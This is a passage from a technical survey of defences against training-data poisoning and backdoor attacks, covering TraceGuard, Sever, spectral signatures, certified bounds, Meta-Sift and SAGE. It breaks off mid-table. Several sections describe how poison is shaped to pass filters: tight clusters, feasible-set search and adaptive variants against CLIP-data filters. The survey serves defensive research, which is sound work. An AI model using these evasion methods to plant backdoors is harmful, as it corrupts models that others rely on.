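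More recent results for malware detectors are no better. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences that work on the detectors' own features. Several of these defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. None of the six consistently stopped the attack, because the poisoned files were valid programs with features close to those of normal ones.

There is little direct evidence that weighting features by how hard they are to fake protects training data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for a related method, a training penalty for models that learn a series of tasks. If the attacker can make only small changes to the data, the most damaging ones push the model in the direction where it is most sensitive, so the penalty should reduce that sensitivity. This resembles the case for not relying on a single feature,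 but the penalty doesn't depend on how hard each feature is to fake. Xiao and colleagues and Severi and colleagues didn't weight features this way either, so their results support the idea only indirectly.

### TraceGuard: looking for agreement between features

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a filter for datasets of images with text, is the most thorough recent attempt to choose features that attackers can't easily hide. It builds on the observation that a few poisoned records must all push the model towards the same mistake, or the much larger amount of clean data will outweigh them. Hiding this common effect should therefore weaken the attack. For example, if an attacker attaches the same phrase to many unrelated pictures, each pair could look plausible, but together the pairs have similar texts and dissimilar images.

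TraceGuard uses CLIP, a public model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar items close together. For each record it finds the ten most similar images and the ten most similar texts, then computes six features:

- *Neighbour support* is really two features. One measures how similar a record's text is to the texts that accompany similar images. The other measures how similar its image is to the images that accompany similar texts. Low values are suspicious.
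- *Neighbour disagreement* measures whether moving to similar images and then to similar texts leads to different records than moving in the opposite order.
- *Support gap* measures how much closer a record is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
- *Phrase frequency* is the share of the dataset that contains the record's most common phrase.
- *Erasure gain* measures how much better the text fits its neighbours after the removal of one phrase.

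TraceGuard then decides what to remove:

1. It ranks the whole dataset in five ways. One ranking combines the two support features and another uses neighbour disagreement alone. Two more pair erasure gain with phrase frequency and with support gap. The last uses each record's most suspicious feature.
2. It counts how many of the five rankings place each record in their top 10%, giving an agreement count from 0 to 5.
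3. It chooses the ranking whose top records have the most agreement from the others.
4. It tries removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%. For each share $p$, it computes the contrast $c$, the average count inside the group minus the average outside. It picks the share with the highest value of $p(c-2)$, provided that $c$ is at least 1.
5. It looks for phrases that many of the suspects share but few other records contain, and forms a new group from every record with those phrases. If there are none, it looks for a sharp drop in feature values just below the most suspicious records.
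6. It removes the new group with the highest contrast, or the original group if no new one qualifies.

Suppose the average count is 4 in the top 5% of the ranking, 3 in the top 10% and 1.9 in the top 20%. The average over the whole dataset is always 0.5, because each of the five rankings flags a tenth of the records. The contrasts are therefore about 3.7, 2.8 and 1.8, and the scores in step 4 are 0.084, 0.078 and −0.05. TraceGuard would start with the top 5%.

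Its features are much more informative than a simple check of whether image and text match, but the best one depends on the attack. This is the share of poison that three features caught when the threshold flagged 5% of clean records:

| Feature | BadCLIP | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | Text-Guided Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text match | 2% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 16% | 90% | 75% | 9% |
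| Phrase frequency | 28% | 2% | 0% | 100% |

Fixed weights would therefore be hard to choose in advance. In one test, Li and colleagues weighted all six features equally, ranked records by their average, and removed as many as TraceGuard did. Across five attacks, 24% to 100% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 0% to 3.2% with TraceGuard.

### How TraceGuard performed under attack

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean records. VDC, the competing filter with the highest recall, caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23% of the clean records. TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison in every attack, but the share of clean records it removed ranged from zero to 16%. After training on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, though one of the attacks had barely worked before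 filtering.

Precision could still be very low. In a test of an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard removed 5% of the dataset, including every poisoned record. Its recall and false-positive rate imply that only about 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned, so about 94% of the removed records were clean. But removing the same number of records at random left the attack with an 89% success rate, compared with 4% after TraceGuard.

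High recall didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. In a separate test with the same attack, removing only the poison TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

The tests with adaptive attackers gave mixed support for the idea that hiding poison weakens it. One adaptation of BadCLIP++ cut recall from 100% to 1%, but also cut the attack's success rate without a defence from 87% to 8%. Varying the wording in Text-Guided Backdoor cut recall from 100% to 13% without weakening the undefended attack on average, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

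TraceGuard is also sensitive to details that a developer might not expect to matter. It caught all the BadCLIP++ poison with one alternative version of CLIP but 1% with another. When the researchers varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison in resampled datasets, TraceGuard caught none at the four nonzero rates they tried below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. The poisoning rate alone can't explain this failure, because TraceGuard caught all the poison in the main test, where the rate was much lower. The surrounding clean data may matter too.

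### What TraceGuard removes when there is no poison

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on clean datasets, where every removal is a mistake. It removed 5% of CC-3M, the set of captioned web images whose hashes so often failed to match. It removed 10% of the training part of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and 5% of COCO's validation part. They then mixed equal numbers of records from these three sources and CIRR, a dataset for image search. TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixture, very unevenly:

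| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| CIRR | Not reported | 25.8% |
| COCO, training part | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.0% | 5.7% |

The share of CC-3M that TraceGuard removed rose eightfold when CC-3M was mixed with other data. TraceGuard ranks records relative to one another, so a record can look suspicious just because its source differs from the others. Agreement between features did not prevent this. Even when TraceGuard filtered CC-3M alone, it removed 43% of the clean records that were in the top 10% on three or more features.

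TraceGuard removes the top 1% even if no group stands out, so it never classifies a dataset as clean and some false positives are unavoidable.

A developer who knows where the records came from could filter each source separately. For the three sources with both figures, this would reduce the average loss from 18% to under 7%. But an attack spread thinly over many sources could become harder to detect, because each source would contain only a few of the poisoned records that TraceGuard needs to compare.

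## Weighting records when nothing has been verified

A developer who has no verified records and doesn't know who supplied the data can still look for unusual records. This works if poison is rare and differs from most of the data in some way the developer can measure. The developer gives each record an outlier score for how unusual it is, then removes the highest-scoring records or lowers their weights.

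### Distance from the centre or from neighbours

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe five common ways to score records, all of which use only the untrusted data:

| Filter | A record's outlier score |
|---|---|
| Centre distance | Its distance from the average record of its class |
| Slab | The same distance, but measured only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes |
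| Neighbour distance | Its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Loss | Its loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | How far it lies outside the data's main directions of variation |

Centre distance works best if each class forms a single cluster. If half the spam advertises loans and half advertises medicines, the average spam email lies between the two groups and resembles neither. Neighbour distance handles this case better, because each email only has to be close to a few others.

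Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested neighbour distance against attacks designed to do as much damage as possible to a linear classifier. They added poison equal to 20% of the training set and measured the classifier's error:

| Task | No poison | Poison, no filter | Poison, filtered |
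|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or legitimate email | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter was less effective when the attacker only flipped labels. In the spam test, with 20% of labels flipped, it reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%. Records with flipped labels do less damage, but they lie closer to the genuine ones.

These results look better than they are because Paudice and colleagues measured distances from a separate set of trusted records as large as the training set (200 emails or 800 digits). A classifier trained on the trusted records alone should have had about the error in the "no poison" column, so the developer could have discarded the untrusted data and done at least as well.

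A developer who has no verified records has to measure distances within the untrusted data. A few poisoned records placed close together then count as one another's neighbours, so they all get low scores.

### Lowering weights in steps

Robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from contaminated data, offers a more gradual method called soft filtering. Every record starts with a weight of 1, and the developer then proceeds as follows:

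1. Compute the weighted average of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
3. Multiply each record's weight by 1 minus its score divided by the highest score.
4. Repeat until the records vary no more than clean data would.

If $\mu$ is the weighted average and $v$ the direction of greatest variance, the score of record $x_i$ is

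$$\tau_i = \left(v \cdot (x_i - \mu)\right)^2$$

and the new weight, in the form given by *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020), is

$$w_i \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{\tau_i}{\tau_{\max}}\right) w_i$$

Suppose ten suppliers each report one number. Eight are honest and report 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 13, which average 10. Two attackers report 30 and 40, which raises the overall average to 15. With single numbers there is only one direction, so each score is the squared distance from 15:

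| Reading | Score | Weight after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49 | 0.92 |
| 9 (two suppliers) | 36 | 0.94 |
| 10 (three suppliers) | 25 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 16 | 0.97 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 225 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 625 | 0 |

The weighted average falls from 15 to 11.6. In the second round, the value 30 has the highest score, so its weight drops to zero and the average falls to 10.04.

The method works because each group of records loses weight in proportion to its total score. In the first round, the two attackers have 850 of the 1,066 points, so they lose 1.36 units of weight, while the eight honest suppliers together lose 0.35. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) proves that, in general, poisoned records lose more weight than clean records as long as scores are much higher than clean data alone would produce.

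The developer therefore has to know how much clean data varies. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) explicitly requires a known limit on the average score of the clean records. In the example, the variance falls from 107 to 30 after one round and to 2.0, the variance of the honest readings, after two. A developer who expected a variance of 1 would run a third round, and the honest supplier who reported 13 would then have the highest score and lose all their weight.

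The choice of direction matters when records have many features. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. An honest record then lies about 100 units from the centre, because small differences in thousands of features add up. A poisoned record shifted by 10 units in one direction lies about 100.5 units from the centre, which is within the normal range, but it is ten standard deviations out along that direction. If 5% of the records share the shift, the variance in that direction is almost six times the normal level, so the filter can find the direction with enough data.

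*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) shows that filters of this kind can estimate an average about as accurately as any method could, and that the error doesn't grow with the number of features. The constants are loose, though. When up to 10% of records are poisoned, one theorem guarantees only that the remaining variance is at most 60 times what a good choice of weights could achieve.

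Lowering weights has little theoretical advantage over removing records. Dong, Hopkins and Li note in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that their filter has nearly the same guarantees whether it lowers weights or removes records.

### Filtering gradients: Sever

Soft filtering protects an average, but most models are more complicated than that. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the same idea to gradients, the changes that individual records would make to the model's parameters. To alter the model, the poisoned records need large gradients that point in a similar direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. Sever works like this:

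1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each record's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each record by its squared distance along it.
4. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, and remove every record that scores at least that much.
5. Retrain on the remaining records and repeat until no more are removed.

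In step 4, Sever keeps each record with a probability of 1 minus the ratio of its score to the highest score. Soft filtering multiplies the record's weight by this same factor instead of randomly keeping or removing it.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron, with 1% poison. The spam filter's error was 7.4% with Sever, 13.4% to 20.5% with other outlier filters and 3% without poison. When they trained a model to predict the activity of drug molecules, with 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the other filters and 1.23 without poison. Sever had the lowest error of the methods tested on both tasks, but 1% poison still more than doubled the spam filter's error.

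### Filtering a network's internal representations

Backdoors require a different measurement. Before a neural network outputs a label, it converts the input into a list of numbers called an internal representation. A network that has learned a backdoor treats the trigger as a strong signal, so the representations of inputs containing the trigger should have something in common, even if the inputs look unrelated.

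In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry used this to find the poison. They trained a network on all the data. For each label, they subtracted the average representation of the records with that label from each record's representation, found the direction in which the results varied most, and removed the records furthest out along it. They then trained a new network on the remaining data. In their experiments, this removed many of the poisoned records, and often all of them. The new network's error rate on inputs with the trigger was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

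The method depends on the poison causing more variation than ordinary differences between clean records do. Hayase and Kong's SPECTRE tries to correct for those differences. It uses robust covariance estimation, which a small amount of poison can't distort much, to estimate how the clean representations vary. The developer can then look for variation beyond that estimate.

Clean-label backdoors can leave no such trace. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash hid 100 poisoned images in a class of several hundred and ran the spectral filter on that class alone. It flagged 135 images. A random selection of that size would have included about 15 poisoned images. The filter caught none in most of the tests and about half in its best one. The poisoned images had almost the same representations as the clean ones. The filter did little better on correctly labeled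 poison in the malware tests by Severi and colleagues.

### How much damage can pass a filter

All these tests use particular attacks, and a new attack might do more damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead calculates a limit on the damage any attack could do.

They assume that the developer discards every record outside a permitted set $F$, such as all records too far from their class centre, and trains on the rest. The attacker adds $\varepsilon$ poisoned records for every clean one. If there are $n$ clean records, and $f_z(\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on record $z$, then the trained model's average loss on the clean data cannot exceed

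$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in F} f_z(\theta)\right]$$

To see why, take any fixed model. The most the attacker can add to its total loss is $\varepsilon$ times its loss on the worst record that passes the filter. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the fixed model's. The trained model's loss on the clean data is only part of its total, so it can't be higher either. So if some model does well on the clean data and not too badly on every permitted record, no attack can do much harm.

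The limit is approximate. It assumes that the test data resembles the training data and that the filter doesn't discard clean records that matter. It also applies only to models with a convex loss, such as linear classifiers, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the centre-distance and slab filters and looked for the most damaging attack on three datasets. They assumed that the developer knew the true class centres:

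| Dataset | Training records | Features | Poison added | Error without poison | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% |

The 4% comes from the attacks they tried. The certified limits, which cover every attack, were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

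No real developer knows the true centres. When the developer estimated them from the poisoned data, the attacker could move them with poison and so change which records passed the filter. Both datasets were still safe with 5% poison or less, but with 30%, error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. A filter that learns what is normal from poisoned data can be much weaker than one with fixed standards.

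### Why irrelevant features help the attacker

The film reviews were vulnerable even though the developer knew the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, one for each word in the vocabulary, most of which reveal little about whether a review is positive.

Suppose honest records vary by about one unit in each feature, and only one feature separates the two classes, whose centres are 5 units apart. With four features, an honest record lies about 2 units from its centre, so the developer can set the cut-off at 3 units, which stops an attacker from placing a record labelled as one class at the centre of the other. With 10,000 features, an honest record lies about 100 units from its centre, so the cut-off has to be at least that high. The attacker can leave the irrelevant features at their average values and move the relevant one by 100 units, which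 is 20 times the distance between the classes.

The slab filter would stop this trick, because it measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres. But it needs the classes to be well separated, and the centres of the positive and negative film reviews are close together compared with the spread of honest reviews along that line. The filter therefore has to accept many reviews that lie well past the opposite centre.

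Dropping irrelevant features first should therefore help, provided the attacker can't influence which ones the developer drops.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues then asked what an attacker who knows the filter can do. They attacked each of the five filters listed earlier with 3% poison, and each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. On Enron this meant about 124 poisoned emails and about 213 removals, so a perfect filter could have caught all the poison. The results were:

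| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 29% |

The same poison got past all five filters, so choosing a different one wouldn't have protected the developer. Older attacks designed without the filters in mind all failed against them, which helps explain why the filters did well in earlier tests.

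The attacks used two ideas. The attacker puts the poison in a few tight groups to get past filters that look for isolated records. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers and a fixed filter based on distance or loss, poison at just two points, one for each label, can do as much damage as any other arrangement. To get past filters that measure distance from a centre, the attacker searches only among records that would pass. This works because 3% poison barely moves the centre, so the attacker can predict the cut-off.

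Filtering by loss fails for a similar reason. The developer scores records with a model already trained on the poison, and that model may fit the poison well. The attacker can aim for a bad model that gives the poisoned records low loss.

These attackers knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training method. When they didn't know the test data, the strongest attack on Enron gave 19.0% error instead of 23.7%. The loss filter also worked much better when the developer used a loss function or training procedure the attacker didn't expect. All the experiments used linear classifiers. The attacks were weaker on the digits and photographs that Steinhardt and colleagues had found hard to attack. On a ten-class digit task, 3% poison raised error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the centre-distance filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter.

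Diakonikolas and colleagues included attacks by Koh and colleagues when they tested Sever, and it held up better than the other filters. But Koh's group had designed those attacks to beat other defences, and suggested attacking Sever directly as a next step.

### Looking for records that are too close together

If poisoned records have to sit in tight groups, a developer can search for those groups. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) do this for beta poisoning in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. Beta poisoning blends several genuine records from one class into a new record and gives it the label of the other class. The poisoned records end up close to one another and to the centre of the wrong class, so a filter that looks for isolated records would miss them.

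Gulciftci and Gursoy tested four defences. The first flags records whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually small. The second flags records that are too close to the centre of the other class, and the third does the same but uses clustering to set the cut-off. The fourth flags a record if the most common label among its nearest neighbours differs from the most common label among a larger set of neighbours.

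With 20% poison, the first two defences caught every poisoned record and flagged no clean ones, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and ships. The clustering defence did almost as well. The label comparison caught at least 98% of the poison, but its precision was only 55% on the digits and 62% on the photographs. This implies it wrongly flagged about 21% and 12% of the clean records.

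The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which records are poisoned. For the first defence, cut-offs between 3 and 5 worked on both datasets, while lower ones missed poisoned records and higher ones flagged clean records. Using the defences based on the other class's centre also requires knowing which class the attacker is imitating.

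They didn't test attackers who knew about the defences, or the attacks by Koh and colleagues. The first defence may miss even tight groups of poisoned records, because by default it averages the distances to a record's nearest neighbours, which can number up to 10% of the dataset. If only 3% of the data is poisoned, most of those neighbours are clean and the average distance may look normal. Using fewer neighbours would help, but the defence would then also flag legitimate near-copies, such as a newsletter sent to many people.

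### Stealthy attacks on regression

Regression models predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. Unlike the attackers in Koh and colleagues' work, this attacker knows the training data but not the defence. Each poisoned record stays fairly close to what a clean model would predict, so it does less damage, and the attacker compensates by adding more poisoned records.

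They tested it on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the training data poisoned. They argue that such high shares are realistic for sensors, since identical devices often have the same security flaw. The defences included Sever and TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the records with the smallest errors. When the attack was stealthiest, most of the defences gave worse predictions than using no defence.

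Part of that harm came from the settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set defences such as Sever and TRIM to reject 40% of the records, however much poison there was. If 5% of the records are poisoned, rejecting 40% discards at least 37% of the legitimate data. The result therefore shows the danger of misjudging the amount of poison as much as a weakness in the scores. But TRIM also failed in a simulated example where it was given the exact amount. Above about 24% poison, the model had moved so far towards the poisoned records that they no longer had the largest errors.

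Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, and keeps the records that are within a few standard deviations of their predictions. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the uncertainty, which widens the band of accepted records. In the simulated example, BayesClean still worked at 30% poison.

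On the real datasets, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them above 20% to 30% poison. DUTI, which uses a small trusted set, also did well on three of the four datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not design an attack against BayesClean itself, so its results are open to the same objection as earlier ones.

BayesClean may also discard a lot of legitimate data. In the tests, it rejected records more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If clean errors follow a bell curve, this would keep only 38% of clean records, though the actual share may differ because the printed formula compares absolute values instead of differences. The defence can still improve predictions, because a simple regression may need only a fraction of the data, but it would be a poor choice where data is scarce.

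### What the guarantees assume

Soft filtering, Sever and the certified limits all bound how far poison can shift the result, but they don't guarantee finding the poison. Each bound depends on facts about the clean data, such as how much it varies or where its class centres are, which the developer can't confirm from poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend their method for comparing defences on known clean datasets during design, because it has to run on clean data.

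Unusual but legitimate records weaken the guarantees further. Sever's guarantee holds only if the clean data is not too heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not too common. Hopkins and colleagues note that extreme values occur naturally in fields such as biology and the study of networks. If the developer sets the limit on variation high enough to keep them, an attacker can hide poison in the same range, but with a low limit the filter removes genuine extremes, as it did with the supplier who reported 13.

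Discarding genuine records can have little effect on overall error. When Paudice and colleagues filtered unpoisoned digits, with a cut-off meant to discard a tenth of the genuine records, error rose from 3.7% to between 3.9% and 4.9%, depending on the filter. But the filters remove the records least like the rest, so most of the harm may fall on rare cases that hardly affect the average. Rare cases can also get the same scores as a small group of poisoned records, and the developer would have to check some of the records to tell which they are.

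## Weighting records with the help of a few verified examples

Without verified records, a developer has to guess which unusual records to trust, and Ren and colleagues point out that the usual rules contradict each other. If the developer suspects wrong labels, they should favour records with a low loss, but if some class has too few examples, they should favour records with a high loss, which are more likely to belong to that class. A small verified set helps because it shows what the model should get right.

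In one test, Ren and colleagues used 5,000 images of handwritten 4s and 9s, with up to 200 times as many 9s as 4s. With ten verified images, split evenly between the two digits, their method kept the rise in error to about two percentage points.

### Learning the weights during training

The method recomputes the record weights at every training step:

1. Take a small batch of training records and a batch of verified records.
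2. Compute each record's gradient.
3. Measure how far each training record's gradient agrees with the average gradient of the verified records. If they agree, training on the record should also lower the loss on the verified set.
4. Set negative values to zero, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and update the model with these weights.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of training record $i$ and $g_j^V$ the gradient of verified record $j$, out of $m$, the weights are

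$$u_i = g_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j^V, \qquad w_i = \frac{\max(u_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(u_k, 0)}$$

Suppose a spam filter counts the words "prize" and "meeting". It starts with a feature weight of zero for both, so it gives every email a 50% chance of being spam. Each email then changes a word's weight in proportion to half the number of times the word appears, upwards for spam and downwards for legitimate email. One verified email is spam and contains "prize" four times. The other is legitimate and contains "meeting" twice. On average they raise "prize" by 1 and lower "meeting" by 0.5. Two training emails arrive:

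| Training email | Label | Change to "prize" | Change to "meeting" | Agreement $u_i$ | Record weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "prize" twice | Spam | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B: "prize" once, "meeting" four times | Not spam | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

B gets a smaller record weight because it would lower the weight of "prize". If an attacker relabeled B as spam, both of its changes would reverse, its agreement would be −0.5, and its record weight would be zero.

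Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, using 1,000 verified images when the labels changed at random and 100 when they all changed to the same class:

| Method | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Accuracy, wrong labels all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Verified images only | 46.6% | 15.9% |
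| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| No defence, then extra training on the verified images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Random weights did almost as well as learned weights when the errors were random, so that test hardly shows whether the method can identify wrong labels. The other test is more informative and closer to an attack, but even there a developer would have reached 85.2% accuracy by stopping ordinary training early and then training further on the verified images. The IBM experiments on removing whole sources had left open whether untrusted data is worth keeping. Here it clearly was, because the verified images alone were far too few to train a good model. Using only 15 verified images reduced accuracy by about two points.

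Ren and colleagues tested this approach on random label errors, not deliberate attacks, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites their work when it credits the approach with reducing the effect of maliciously corrupted labels. Clean-label poison would probably keep much of its weight, because a correctly labeled image changes the model in mostly the same way as the verified images of its class.

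The weights can also become unreliable late in training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar method for very wide networks and two classes. It proves that the weights of correctly labeled records first rise to 1 while those of mislabeled records fall to 0. But once the model fits the verified set closely, the gradients on that set almost vanish. Small approximation errors can then determine the weights, and mislabeled records can regain influence.

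Their alternative compares each record's internal representation and label with those of the verified records, so it doesn't depend on the remaining loss. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels changed to related classes and 2,000 verified images, it reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier method and 42.7% for ordinary training. Both the proof and the tests cover only wrong labels.

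### Correcting labels instead of removing records

A developer may prefer to correct a wrong label and keep the record. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, designed DUTI for this purpose. It looks for the fewest label changes that would make a model trained on the data agree with the verified records. If $Y'$ is the new set of labels and $\theta$ the model trained on them, DUTI roughly minimises

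$$L_V(\theta) + L(\theta, Y') + \gamma \times \text{share of labels changed}$$

where $L_V$ is the loss on the verified records and $L$ the loss on the training records with their new labels. A high $\gamma$ discourages changes. DUTI starts with a value that allows only a few, then keeps halving it until it has flagged more records than an expert is willing to check. The records it flags first are the most suspicious.

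In one test, 133 of 400 handwritten digits had wrong labels, and DUTI used 160 verified digits to find them. It proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 before it had flagged 200 images. An expert checking the flagged images would therefore have reviewed about three or fewer for each correction.

DUTI looks only for wrong labels, so it can't find clean-label poison. It can also flag correct labels if the model's predictions conflict with the verified records for another reason, for example because the model is too simple for the task or was trained on few similar records. The tests on real data used at most 1,000 training records.

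### When the verified set contains poison

All these methods assume that the verified records are clean. The warning that five defences collapse when less than 1% of their clean set is poisoned comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*. Their detailed results vary more than that:

| Defence | Poisoned records in the "clean" set | Measure | With a clean set | With the contaminated set |
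|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection of backdoored models (50% is guessing) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Only I-BAU failed with less than 1% contamination, but the table gives just one level for each defence, so the others might fail at lower levels too. MW-Net, which learns record weights from a verified set, tolerated the most contamination. Even with a fifth of its verified set mislabeled, accuracy was about 12 points higher than with no defence. But those labeling errors were random, and an attacker might choose more harmful ones.

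Having people check the images doesn't solve the problem. The 48 annotators who missed over 86% of clean-label poison worked for three data-labeling companies, and each inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They caught about 92% of the images with flipped labels and 89% of those with both the image and the label altered. But they did little better than chance on clean-label poison, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of it. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

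If annotators with these error rates checked 1,000 images, 100 of them clean-label poison, they would approve about 86 poisoned images and 818 clean ones. The approved set would be 9.5% poisoned, compared with 10% before the check. However, CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and annotators might do better with larger ones. A developer can avoid the problem by taking the verified records from a trusted source that the attacker can't reach.

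### Selecting a clean set automatically

Zeng and colleagues also propose a way to find clean records when all the data is untrusted. Their method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned records. It therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If $v_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for putting record $i$ in the training part, the aim is to maximise

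$$\sum_i (1 - v_i)\, f_i(\theta^*(v))$$

where $\theta^*(v)$ is the model trained with those weights. Testing every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. In a second pass, train a small network that assigns each record a weight based on its loss, adjusting the network to increase the sum above.
3. Repeat with different random seeds to get several pairs of models and weighting networks.
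4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, then average the weights it gets from all the pairs.
5. Select the images with the highest average weights in each class.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under each of 12 attacks, and none were poisoned. Defences worked about as well with these images as with a genuinely clean set. Zeng and colleagues then used full knowledge of the method and the data to alter the poison so that it would get high weights, but the 1,000 selected images were still clean.

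Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model. It also assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. Because it favours images that keep a high weight when altered, its selection may contain few rare cases. A defence that treats the selected images as the standard could reject rare but genuine records.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes another way to build a clean set. The method starts with a few records per class that belong to the majority group inside a network and whose nearest neighbours stay in the same class from layer to layer, then adds more records.

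### SAGE: voting with verified poison

An investigator checking records to confirm that some are clean may also find poisoned ones. SAGE, the method by Han and colleagues, uses both. The poisoned examples show where the attack is, so SAGE doesn't have to treat everything unusual as suspicious.

A classifier trained on only 22 verified images would memorise them. SAGE instead uses a network that the developer trains in advance on other data, in this case CIFAR-100. The network turns each image into 256 numbers, and training teaches it to give similar numbers to images with the same label. Training took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

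For CIFAR-10, the verified set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images from the attacked class. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22 and lets them vote, giving more weight to the ones it most resembles. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, with a maximum of 1, and let $p_j$ be 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The image's poison score is

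$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, p_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The higher the value of $\tau$, the more the closest verified images dominate the vote. These are invented examples with $\tau = 13$:

| Image | Similarity to the two verified poisons | Similarity to the two clean images of its class | Similarity to the other clean images | Score | Result |
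|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.93 | Removed |
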